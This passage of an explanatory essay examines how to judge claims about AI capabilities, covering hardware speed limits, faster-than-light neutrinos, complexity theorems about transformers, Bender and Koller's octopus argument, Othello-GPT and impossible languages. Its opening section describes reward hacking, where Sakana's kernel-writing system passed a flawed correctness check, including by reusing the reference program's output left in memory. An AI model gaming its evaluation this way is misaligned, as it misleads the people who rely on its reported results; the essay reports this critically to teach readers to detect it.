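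- The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, about 96 megabytes in all. Its memory can move 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The chip can do both at once, so the larger figure is the limit. Any kernel that seems to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the work.

Suppose the ordinary program takes 0.2 milliseconds. The best possible kernel would then be about 1.4 times as fast. A reported hundredfold speed-up would mean a time of 0.002 milliseconds, about one-seventieth of the time the arithmetic needs. A reader can therefore tell that the report contains an error without seeing the code.

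A hundredfold speed-up can still be possible within the limit if the original program is very wasteful. The calculation also assumes 16-bit numbers, and the chip can work faster with less precise ones. Most importantly, it assumes that the kernel has to do all the arithmetic. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found some problems in the set whose answer was the same for every input. A kernel that returned that constant would be correct and far faster than the limit for the full calculation. The limit must therefore be calculated from the least work that could produce the correct answer, which may be much less than the original program did.

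In Sakana's case, outsiders found the fault by examining the kernels. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user with the discovery. Sakana apologised and explained that a memory-handling weakness in its test program had sometimes let the system skip the correctness check. The Stanford lab describes a trick of this kind, in which the evaluation code reads a kernel's output from the same region of memory that the reference program uses. A kernel can therefore pass without doing anything, because the reference program's answer is still there. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task.

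Checking against the hardware limit could have exposed the worst of these kernels on the day of the announcement, but it could not have located the bug. It also would not have shown whether language models can write faster kernels in general, and Clark still thought some of the results were impressive. A kernel that stays within the limit may still be cheating, since cheating kernels can also run at believable speeds. The Stanford lab recommends reading the code of any kernel with a high score, even after it has passed every automatic check.

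### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. Its detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away. The particles, which pass through rock almost unhindered, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team put its uncertainty at roughly 10 nanoseconds, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

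Physicists doubted the result because special relativity, which a century of experiments supports, allows no particle to overtake light. They also had evidence from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star some 168,000 light years away reached the earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so the result could still be right if only energetic neutrinos travelled faster than light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon calculated that such neutrinos would lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons, and that few of the most energetic ones would reach Italy intact. ICARUS, a neighbouring detector, found no sign of this energy loss.

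The OPERA team asked other physicists to look for a mistake and did not claim to have overturned relativity. Its first analysis compared the arrival times with long pulses of protons, which left some doubt about when each neutrino set out. CERN then sent pulses of about three nanoseconds, so that the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos from this run also seemed to be about 60 nanoseconds early. That ruled out the shape of the pulses as the cause, but the second run used the same clocks and cables as the first.

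The team found the fault early in 2012. A badly connected optical fibre had delayed the time signal from a satellite receiver to the detector's main clock by about 73 nanoseconds. The clock ran behind, so the neutrinos' recorded arrival times were too early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had partly hidden the first. Later that year, OPERA, ICARUS and two other detectors at Gran Sasso all measured speeds consistent with that of light.

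Relativity gave physicists good reason to expect an error in the faster-than-light neutrino result, as the hardware limit did for Sakana's kernels. In both cases, somebody still had to inspect the equipment or the code to find the error. A neutrino that really travelled faster than light would have forced physicists to revise much of their subject, whereas a kernel that really exceeded the H100's limit would show only that someone had the chip's specifications wrong. Physicists were therefore right to demand more evidence before accepting the neutrino result.

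### What an input carries

No system, however intelligent, can recover information that has never reached it. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. If a fact can affect a system's output only through a certain input, the output cannot carry more information about the fact than the input does. This limit may not hold if the fact also reaches the system by a route that nobody has noticed.

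Guessing a truly random draw is the clearest case. Suppose a machine picks one of five cards with equal probability, independently of everything the guesser knows or does. Whatever the guesser's method, the chance of a hit is

P(hit) = P(guess 1) × 1/5 + … + P(guess 5) × 1/5 = 1/5

since the probabilities of the five guesses add up to one. This rules out any method that reliably scores more than 20%. It does not rule out a lucky session.

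In *Testing Noetic Potential in Large Language Models*, Boyle (2025) tried this with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. On 19 May 2025, he opened a card-guessing game on a parapsychology website and asked the model, on a separate phone, which of five cards hid a picture. He clicked on the card it chose, and the website then drew and revealed the right one. He told the model the answer and asked for its next guess. In 100 trials over about half an hour, the model had 32 hits, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Pure guessing gives a result this far from 20 about once in 200 such sessions (p = .005). Boyle tentatively suggested that a non-biological system might have access to "non-local information".

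His experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the website used a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule. The website's operators have not published the rule. Earlier draws could therefore, in principle, carry information about later ones. But it is hard to believe that the model worked out the rule. Boyle found no sign that it improved with feedback, and 10 of its 32 hits came in the first 17 trials, when it had seen very few draws.

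Luck is a better explanation. Boyle had not registered his plan in advance, so readers cannot be sure that a less successful session would have been published. He lists chance, predictable draws and unconscious cues from the experimenter as possible explanations, and calls for a registered repeat with a well-tested generator. That would be a much stronger test, but the theorem still would not prove precognition impossible, because it assumes that the draw is independent of the guess, which anyone who believes in precognition denies. The case against precognition has to come from physics and the record of earlier experiments.

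People are much worse at judging how much information an ordinary photograph contains than at judging what someone guessing a random draw has to go on. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, by the pseudonymous writer Expertium, describes a video in which Trevor Rainbolt, an expert at working out where photographs were taken, correctly places a picture of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. He also identifies Jordan from its pavement, and can name a country after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second.

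A photograph of blue sky records the exact shade of blue, how it changes across the frame, and any marks the camera leaves. Someone who has studied enough photographs may know which of these go with which country. A sceptic might have called the Indonesian answer impossible because blue sky looks the same everywhere, but that is a claim about what most people notice.

The video is weak evidence that Rainbolt can do this reliably, because a viewer cannot tell how many other skies he got wrong. A tester could measure his accuracy, or an AI system's, by using a fixed set of such pictures and counting every answer. The tester could then replace each photograph with the same plain blue rectangle. Nobody should beat chance on these, and if someone did, the answers must be leaking in some other way, perhaps through the file names.

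### What a transformer can compute

Theorems about computation limit what a system can work out from its input. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer does an enormous number of calculations at once, but the layers have to run one after another, and their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. Each pass through the stack produces one token, which is a word or part of a word.

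In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the problems a transformer can solve in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve any problem in this class with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The components may include threshold gates, which check whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model become only slightly more precise as the input gets longer.

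TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting, but probably not tracking objects through a long series of moves. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth, second and fifth". A person would find the final order by going through the swaps one at a time. Most specialists believe that circuits of the kind TC⁰ allows cannot find the final order for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

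If they are right, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem rules out a report that a transformer, answering immediately, gives the right final order for lists of swaps of every length. It does not rule out a report that a model did so for lists of 20 swaps, because a big enough transformer can handle any fixed length. To use the theorem against that second report, a critic would have to show separately that the model has too few layers or is too small.

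The limit changes if the model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token then depends on a pass that can read all the earlier ones, so a longer text gives the model more steps in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a suitable transformer can solve the cup problem by writing down the new order after every swap. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

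Mathematicians have proved that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of every size lies outside P. A report that a transformer played perfectly on all of them, using a number of written steps that was only polynomial in the board size, would therefore be false. The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which has only one board size.

The results also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal internal settings. Training may never find those settings, so the second theorem cannot confirm a report that a real model solves the cup problem.

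Critics today often apply the one-pass limit to systems that don't work in a single pass. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, leading models have commonly written long chains of thought before answering. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra used more than one pass to play the ARC-AGI-3 games, because it acted, saw the result and acted again.

### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

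In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove a more ambitious theorem, that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like or human-level cognition by training it on data. They do not deny that such a system is possible in principle, but they claim that the time and data needed would grow astronomically as the situations it had to handle became more complex.

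They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Human behaviour is a probability distribution D over pairs, each made up of a situation s and something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can draw perfect examples from D and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

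Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as n, the length of the situation's description, increases. Dr Ingenia does not need to succeed every time. The standard is deliberately low, so that failing to meet it would imply failing at anything harder.

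The proof uses a problem already known to be intractable, meaning that no practical method solves it in general, given the usual unproven assumptions of computer science. The solver receives examples of questions with their yes-or-no answers, along with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must determine which is true.

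If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, it could be used to solve this puzzle quickly. Dr Ingenia could give the method the puzzle's examples, let it produce a program, and test that program on new examples. If the program did better than chance, the first alternative would be true. If repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. Since no fast solution to the puzzle exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists either.

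The paper calls existing AI systems "decoys". It concludes that, however impressive these systems seem, they must behave unlike people in an exponentially large number of situations, and that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. It applies this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception. A reader who accepted all of this would expect any report of human-like performance in these areas to fail under closer testing.

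Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires the learning method to work on examples from the puzzle, which can come from almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on the puzzle without any contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew.

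Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to a different subject. The mathematics does not depend on the data being about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The same reasoning would imply that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although programs have done so since 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

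Requiring that a computer can sample D efficiently does not fill the gap, because it still allows data from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that no learner is likely to find the pattern. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. People can follow a scrambling algorithm, but Guerzhoy argues that they usually need pen and paper to do so, and that the learner's task may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Real learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. A bias that suits human behaviour could make that behaviour learnable even though no method can learn everything.

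His objection shows that the proof fails but, as he says, it does not show that learning human-level cognition is feasible. Repairing the proof would require a description of human behaviour precise enough to show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and no such description exists.

The dispute has changed little since. In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the original conclusion and added that the sun will die before anyone creates artificial general intelligence by machine learning, but its main text does not address Guerzhoy's objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) supports him on the general point. It sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they rely on and finds that even those that can be stated mathematically are far from proven, usually because cognitive science is not developed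 enough or because a worst-case result does not settle the average case.

A worst-case result shows that every method fails on some instance of a problem, but it doesn't show that a particular system faced such an instance. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. No one knows a method that is fast on every list, but a computer can quickly decide any list in which each condition mentions only two variables. A critic who calls a particular list intractable has to show that it is among the hard ones.

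Even a repaired proof would therefore rule out very few reports about AI systems. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish general human cognition from narrow tasks such as chess. Their theorem is also about resembling people, which many tasks do not require. For example, whether a mathematical proof is correct does not depend on how human the method that produced it was.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture. This conclusion needs the further premise that a machine must model such a system fully to act intelligently in the world. Weather forecasters cannot fully model the complex system they study, but their forecasts for tomorrow are still useful. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high test scores to contamination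 (test questions or answers having been in a model's training data), badly made tests and companies' efforts to raise their scores. A reader can check these ordinary explanations without settling whether general intelligence is possible.

### Four ways a sound theorem can miss

The essayist Gwern makes a similar complaint about people who expect complexity theory to keep the effects of AI small, which is that they neglect the many conditions under which its theorems hold. Suppose a company reports that a language model planned good routes for its delivery vans. A critic calls this impossible, because finding the shortest route through a list of stops is a famously intractable problem and transformers can compute very little in one pass. Before accepting the objection, a reader should check four things:

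1. Does the theorem describe the system that the company used? The one-pass limit does not apply if the model worked through the route in writing.
2. Does the report claim an exact answer or a good one? The company said only that the routes were good. For ordinary distances, a method from 1976 quickly finds a round trip at most 50% longer than the shortest.
3. Is the theorem about the worst case or about cases like this one? In 2006 researchers found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, although no known method could do the same for every set of that size.
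4. Could the system use outside tools? A limit on what the model can compute by itself does not apply to an ordinary route-planning program that it runs.

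## Testing the ground: arguments from how the system is built

People who reject a report about an AI system more often argue from how the system works than from a theorem. They may say, for example, that a language model only predicts the next word, so it cannot have done what the report describes. People made the same kind of argument about machines long before language models existed.

### Poe and the chess automaton

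In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel toured the United States with a mechanical figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a cabinet and played chess. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 the Southern Literary Messenger published his essay arguing, correctly, that a man was hiding inside.

Poe based part of his case on what a machine could do. He compared the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II* (Ellison, 2017) quotes his verdict that there was "no analogy, whatever" between them. A calculation follows fixed steps to its result, but a chess player has to respond to whatever the opponent does. Poe also noticed that the automaton sometimes lost, whereas a "pure machine", he wrote, "would always win". He thought that once an inventor knew how to make a machine play chess, making it beat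 everyone would be no harder in principle than making it win one game.

Both arguments were wrong. A machine can follow a rule for replying to any position and still lose if the rule is bad, as the chess programs of the 1950s did against ordinary players. Library of America (2018) notes that Poe was overconfident about logic-based machines and wrong in many of his guesses about the trick.

Poe's observations were much better evidence. He saw the cloth over the figure's left shoulder stir about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move during those two seconds, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned. Something other than Maelzel was therefore following the opponent's board. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* repeated another of Poe's clues, that Maelzel's attendant, Schlumberger, had no obvious duties and was always missing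 during the game. The exhibitions stopped when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond.

Poe valued these clues less than his theory. He wrote in a footnote that he had already settled the matter, and that he offered the observations for friends who would find them more persuasive than an "a priori demonstration". But unlike the evidence of the missing attendant, his theory would also have ruled out a real chess machine.

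### The missing premise

The argument against language models has the same form:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and it produces its answers one token at a time.
2. Nothing that developers train in this way could come to do X.
3. The model therefore did not do X, whatever the report says.

People usually state the first premise and skip to the conclusion. The first premise is roughly true. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that current models are next-token predictors, but adds that developers train them further on example instructions and human ratings, which changes the same internal settings. The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which needs its own evidence.

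A system may have to do other things to predict text well. Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 23 =". If this multiplication was in the system's training data, the system can copy the answer, 110,791. Otherwise, it needs some way of calculating it. Training rewards the system for producing the right digits, however it gets them.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer learned addition in which the numbers wrap round to zero after 112, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others, but after much more training it could do nearly all of them. The researchers examined its internal calculations and found that it was converting the numbers into angles and adding them as rotations around a circle, a method nobody had programmed. The experiment shows that a critic cannot simply assume that training on prediction produces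 only memorised answers, though it does not show that a large language model has a general method for any particular task.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known defence of a premise like the missing one is by two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between form and something outside language:

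M ⊆ E × I

In "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker uses the expression to achieve. For example, M pairs the words "Open the window!" with the wish to have a certain window open. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, sees many examples of e and none of i. They conclude that it has no way to learn which belong together, however much text it sees.

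They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. A finds this meaningful because she assumes a person meant it. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer has to connect the words with real objects.

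They make the same point with the programming language Java. A model that had seen only the text of programs, without any inputs or outputs, could not know what happens when a computer runs them. They admit that this test is unfair but say that is the point, because it shows what the training data lack. They also concede that real collections of Java code contain tests that pair inputs with outputs. They treat these as partial grounding, meaning a partial link to something outside the text, which a learner could use only if its developers had equipped it to recognise such tests.

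Bender and Koller think the octopus could not keep giving good answers without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They overlook the possibility of a general method, like the one the transformer learned for adding numbers without memorising every sum.

### What the argument predicted

Bender and Koller make a claim about meaning and predictions about performance, and the predictions could be wrong even if the claim is right. They discuss systems that learned to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, without example translations. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they write, that would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their claim about meaning is then compatible with any level of performance, so it can neither be refuted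 by a reported performance nor rule one out.

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" made predictions about performance that could be tested. They asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue a story in which someone with only sticks was running from a bear. One continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of five attempts gave eight. They argued that this problem was beyond not only GPT-2 but "any pure LM".

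The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. About six weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given some worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. They searched its training data for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them, so memorising those sums cannot explain most of the score. Bender and Koller had treated arithmetic as a world outside language, but ordinary text evidently contains enough information about it for a model to learn some of it.

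The bear example is a less clean test today. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but their developers have trained them on human ratings and often on pictures, as well as on text. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with such extra data might learn some meaning. A good answer from one of these chatbots therefore does not refute their argument about systems trained only on text, and that argument gives no reason to reject a report about the chatbot.

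### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe a common mistake in this debate, which they call the "redescription fallacy". A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity simply because its workings can be described in less impressive terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner say the argument is valid only with evidence that a system fitting that description inherently cannot have the capacity.

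The same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to brains. A brain consists of cells that move charged atoms across membranes and release chemicals at their junctions. No charged atom can do algebra, so by this reasoning nobody can. The description of the brain is accurate, but we can't infer from it what billions of such cells can do together.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a related point about levels of description. Someone could equally say that a language model only multiplies numbers. A critic who calls it a next-token predictor has already chosen a higher-level description because it explains more, and there may be reasons to go higher still.

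Another version of the argument holds that a model trained on human writing can only produce an average of what people have already written. Lin replies that a model learns a whole distribution, including rare patterns, and that the surrounding software affects which patterns appear. His example is AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose solutions and an automatic evaluator selects the best. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin attributes such results to the search and the evaluator as well as the model, and expects less from this approach where nobody can score the answers clearly. A sceptic who is right about the model alone may therefore still be wrong to reject a report about the whole system.

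### Why the workings still matter

People have good reasons to keep a model's workings in mind. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines a model completing three phrases. It writes that Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, that Frodo returned to the Shire, and that "little star" follows "Twinkle twinkle". A reader knows that the first is a historical fact, the second an event in a novel and the third a line from a nursery rhyme. The bare model produces a likely continuation each time, so anyone who relies on its answers has to keep track of the difference.

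Shanahan takes a similar view of reasoning. A theorem prover is a program that can be trusted because it derives each step by the rules of logic. A model may write an equally convincing proof without that guarantee. He would fully trust the model's reasoning only if someone examined its internal workings and found a mechanism that followed the rules of logic.

These arguments give more reason to doubt that a model has a capability, which has to be reliable, than to deny that it once gave a correct answer. Shanahan himself writes that next-token prediction can solve some reasoning problems that were not in the training data, "even if unreliably". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objects to reductionist readings of his earlier paper. In that paper he wrote that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now thinks he should have written "cast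 as".

People can also read too much into what researchers find inside a model. A probe is a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the locations of places from the language model Llama-2, and their paper went viral as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with a small neural network that they had not trained. They fed it blurred coordinates of places mixed with irrelevant data, and a probe still recovered a rough map. They also tested principal component analysis, an old method of summarising data that nobody believes understands economics. When they applied it to the interest rates on US government bonds, its first two components closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term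 and short-term rates.

The warning is justified, because a successful probe shows only that the information is present. But the experiment behind it used a network that was given the coordinates, while Llama-2 received only the names of the places, so it does not show that Llama-2's map was spurious. A better test would compare a trained network with an untrained one, then change the internal information to see whether the output changes.

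### Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out such a test in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of 20 million games of random legal moves. The records listed only the squares the players chose, without the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the board.

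Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. That copy's top-ranked move was still almost always legal in those games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best ones were wrong about 1.7% of the time on the trained network, and about a quarter of the time on an untrained one. Finally, they changed the network's internal activity mid-game until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that cannot arise in a real game, so the network was using the information the probe had found.

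Later work complicated this result. In 2024, researchers who examined the network suggested that it relied more on many local rules, each covering a few squares, than on one compact method. That year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether such networks treat different sequences of moves as equivalent when they lead to the same board. The network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly. Vafa's team also trained a transformer on taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but the street map implied by its predictions included roads that do not exist, and it handled detours poorly.

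Othello-GPT is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nothing trained to predict sequences can keep track of a situation it never observes. But it is weak evidence about language models in general, because Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the network was trained on an enormous number of games. The taxi experiment shows that good predictions can also come from a poor model of the world.

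### Impossible languages

Linguists disagree about another supposed limit. In 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". No known human language has certain kinds of rule, such as one that places a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Chomsky's view implies that a language model would learn such a rule as easily as a natural one.

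Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training small versions of GPT-2 on English and on impossible languages made by altering it. Some of these shuffled or reversed the words. Another moved the verb's ending four words to the right, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The models learned the impossible languages less well than English, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less accurately.

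*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reviews the objections to this experiment. Hunter pointed out that the English ending is next to its verb, while the altered one is several words away, so the models may have struggled with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer comparison would use a rule that also links distant words but depends on phrases, as the rules of human languages do. Yang and colleagues tested more languages and mostly agreed with Kallini's result, but found that one impossible form of Italian was easier to predict than real Italian.

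Leivada and colleagues then ran their own experiment, measuring surprisal, the negative logarithm of a sentence's probability, in eight trained models for 50 sets of sentences. The sentences in one set began "John was craving a glass of" and ended with "cold water", "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". In all eight models, sentences like the one about laptops had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones like "water cold", although the ungrammatical ones should have had the highest surprisal if it measured grammar. Seven of the models showed no significant difference between odd sentences like the one about tears and ungrammatical ones, and in the eighth the odd ones had higher surprisal.

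This is good evidence that low probability is not a reliable sign of bad grammar, but weaker evidence about impossible languages. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English, but French normally puts adjectives such as "cold" after the noun, so people can learn a language with that order. The models had also trained on ordinary text, so the experiment could not show how easily they would learn a rule from an impossible language. Leivada and colleagues also reject the sweeping form of Chomsky's claim, because the models separated well-formed sentences from faulty ones to a good degree.

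The dispute is still open. Its outcome affects whether linguists can learn anything about people from language models, but it matters much less for judging a report that a model wrote good English or solved a problem. Chomsky objects that these systems can learn too much, and a system that can learn impossible languages may also learn possible ones.

### When the argument carries weight

An argument that a system cannot do something because of how it is built is much stronger when it is based on a specific input, memory or operation that the task requires and the system lacks, and when a test confirms that it is missing. General descriptions such as "autocomplete" do not identify what is missing.

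Access to a database is an example of an input. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while several models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A sceptic would have had good reason to doubt a report that an unaided model got nearly all of these questions right, but the same reason would not apply to GeneGPT, even though it also works by predicting tokens.

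Arguments about memory also depend on which part of the system they describe. A model's internal settings do not change while people use it, but Lin distinguishes those settings from the text currently given to the model and from records that the product stores elsewhere. If a chatbot recalls something a user told it a month ago, the software may have saved the earlier conversation and added part of it to the new prompt. A critic therefore cannot dismiss the report as impossible just because the settings are fixed. To test whether stored records explain the recall, the user could delete them and ask again.

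*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) identifies looking ahead as a missing operation. In its example, several paths lead out from one point. The model is given a jumbled list of the links between neighbouring points and has to write out the path to a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must trace the correct path to its end before choosing. After that, it can follow the links.

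Training usually gives the model the correct path up to each point and has it predict the next step. The model can get every step after the first right by following links, so it gets little useful practice at looking ahead. In the experiments, models trained this way chose the first step no better than chance, which is one in five if there are five paths. The same kind of transformer succeeded when it was trained to write the path backwards from the goal, because each step was then easy. The failure therefore came from the training method, not the transformer itself.

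This is a good reason to doubt a report that a model trained in the usual way on these puzzles solved them without working backwards. But, like the one-pass limit, it gives little reason to doubt that a modern system planned a journey, because the system may have worked through the problem in writing or used other software.

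## Testing the ground: arguments from what else the system can or cannot do

Some people reject a report because of something else the same system did. In early 2026, for example, many chatbots advised people to walk to a car wash and leave the car at home. A sceptic may argue that a system that makes such a mistake cannot have proved a new theorem, so the report of the proof must be false. An enthusiast may argue that a system that proves theorems cannot have made such a mistake, so the user must have written a bad prompt.

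Both arguments rely on the order in which people acquire abilities. Almost anyone who can prove a theorem can also work out that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so both inferences would be reasonable about a person. Applying them to an AI system requires showing that it acquires abilities in the same order.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues against that assumption. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system may do well with some and badly with others. To rank systems on a single scale, someone would have to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such choice would be arbitrary, and that another equally plausible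 choice would give a different ranking.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman skills with errors few people would make, even within one subject, because these systems have a different architecture from the brain and did not evolve to find food or mates.

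Their main example is image classifiers, which can badly mislabel a picture they had labelled correctly after someone alters it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people cannot see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers had not learned what the objects were. Optical illusions show that people have blind spots too, but nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

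A system's failure on one task can be evidence about its ability on another, because abilities can be related without forming a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that sceptics cannot use a bizarre failure as evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that enthusiasts cannot use a high IQ-test score as evidence for humanlike abilities. Suppose 60% of the models that can prove a certain kind of theorem fail the car-wash question, and 80% of those that cannot prove it fail. Learning that a model fails the question then multiplies the odds that it can prove such a theorem by 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. That is some evidence against a report of a proof, but far too little to dismiss it.

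### When one ability is evidence about another

The inference is much stronger if one task is a step in the other. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player has to move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the nine again. The shortest solution for n disks therefore takes

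2 × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

moves. If a model reliably failed with nine disks, a reader would have good reason to doubt a report that it reliably wrote out solutions for ten under the same conditions. An ordinary explanation, such as the model having memorised the ten-disk solution, would be more likely.

A system's failure at one step counts against a report that it completed a task only if it had to take that step. A model that makes mistakes when it lists the moves itself may still be able to write a short program that lists them correctly. Failure at one task can also count against reported success at another when both need the same kind of input. If a model cannot open image files, its failure to describe a photograph is a good reason to doubt that it read a scanned letter.

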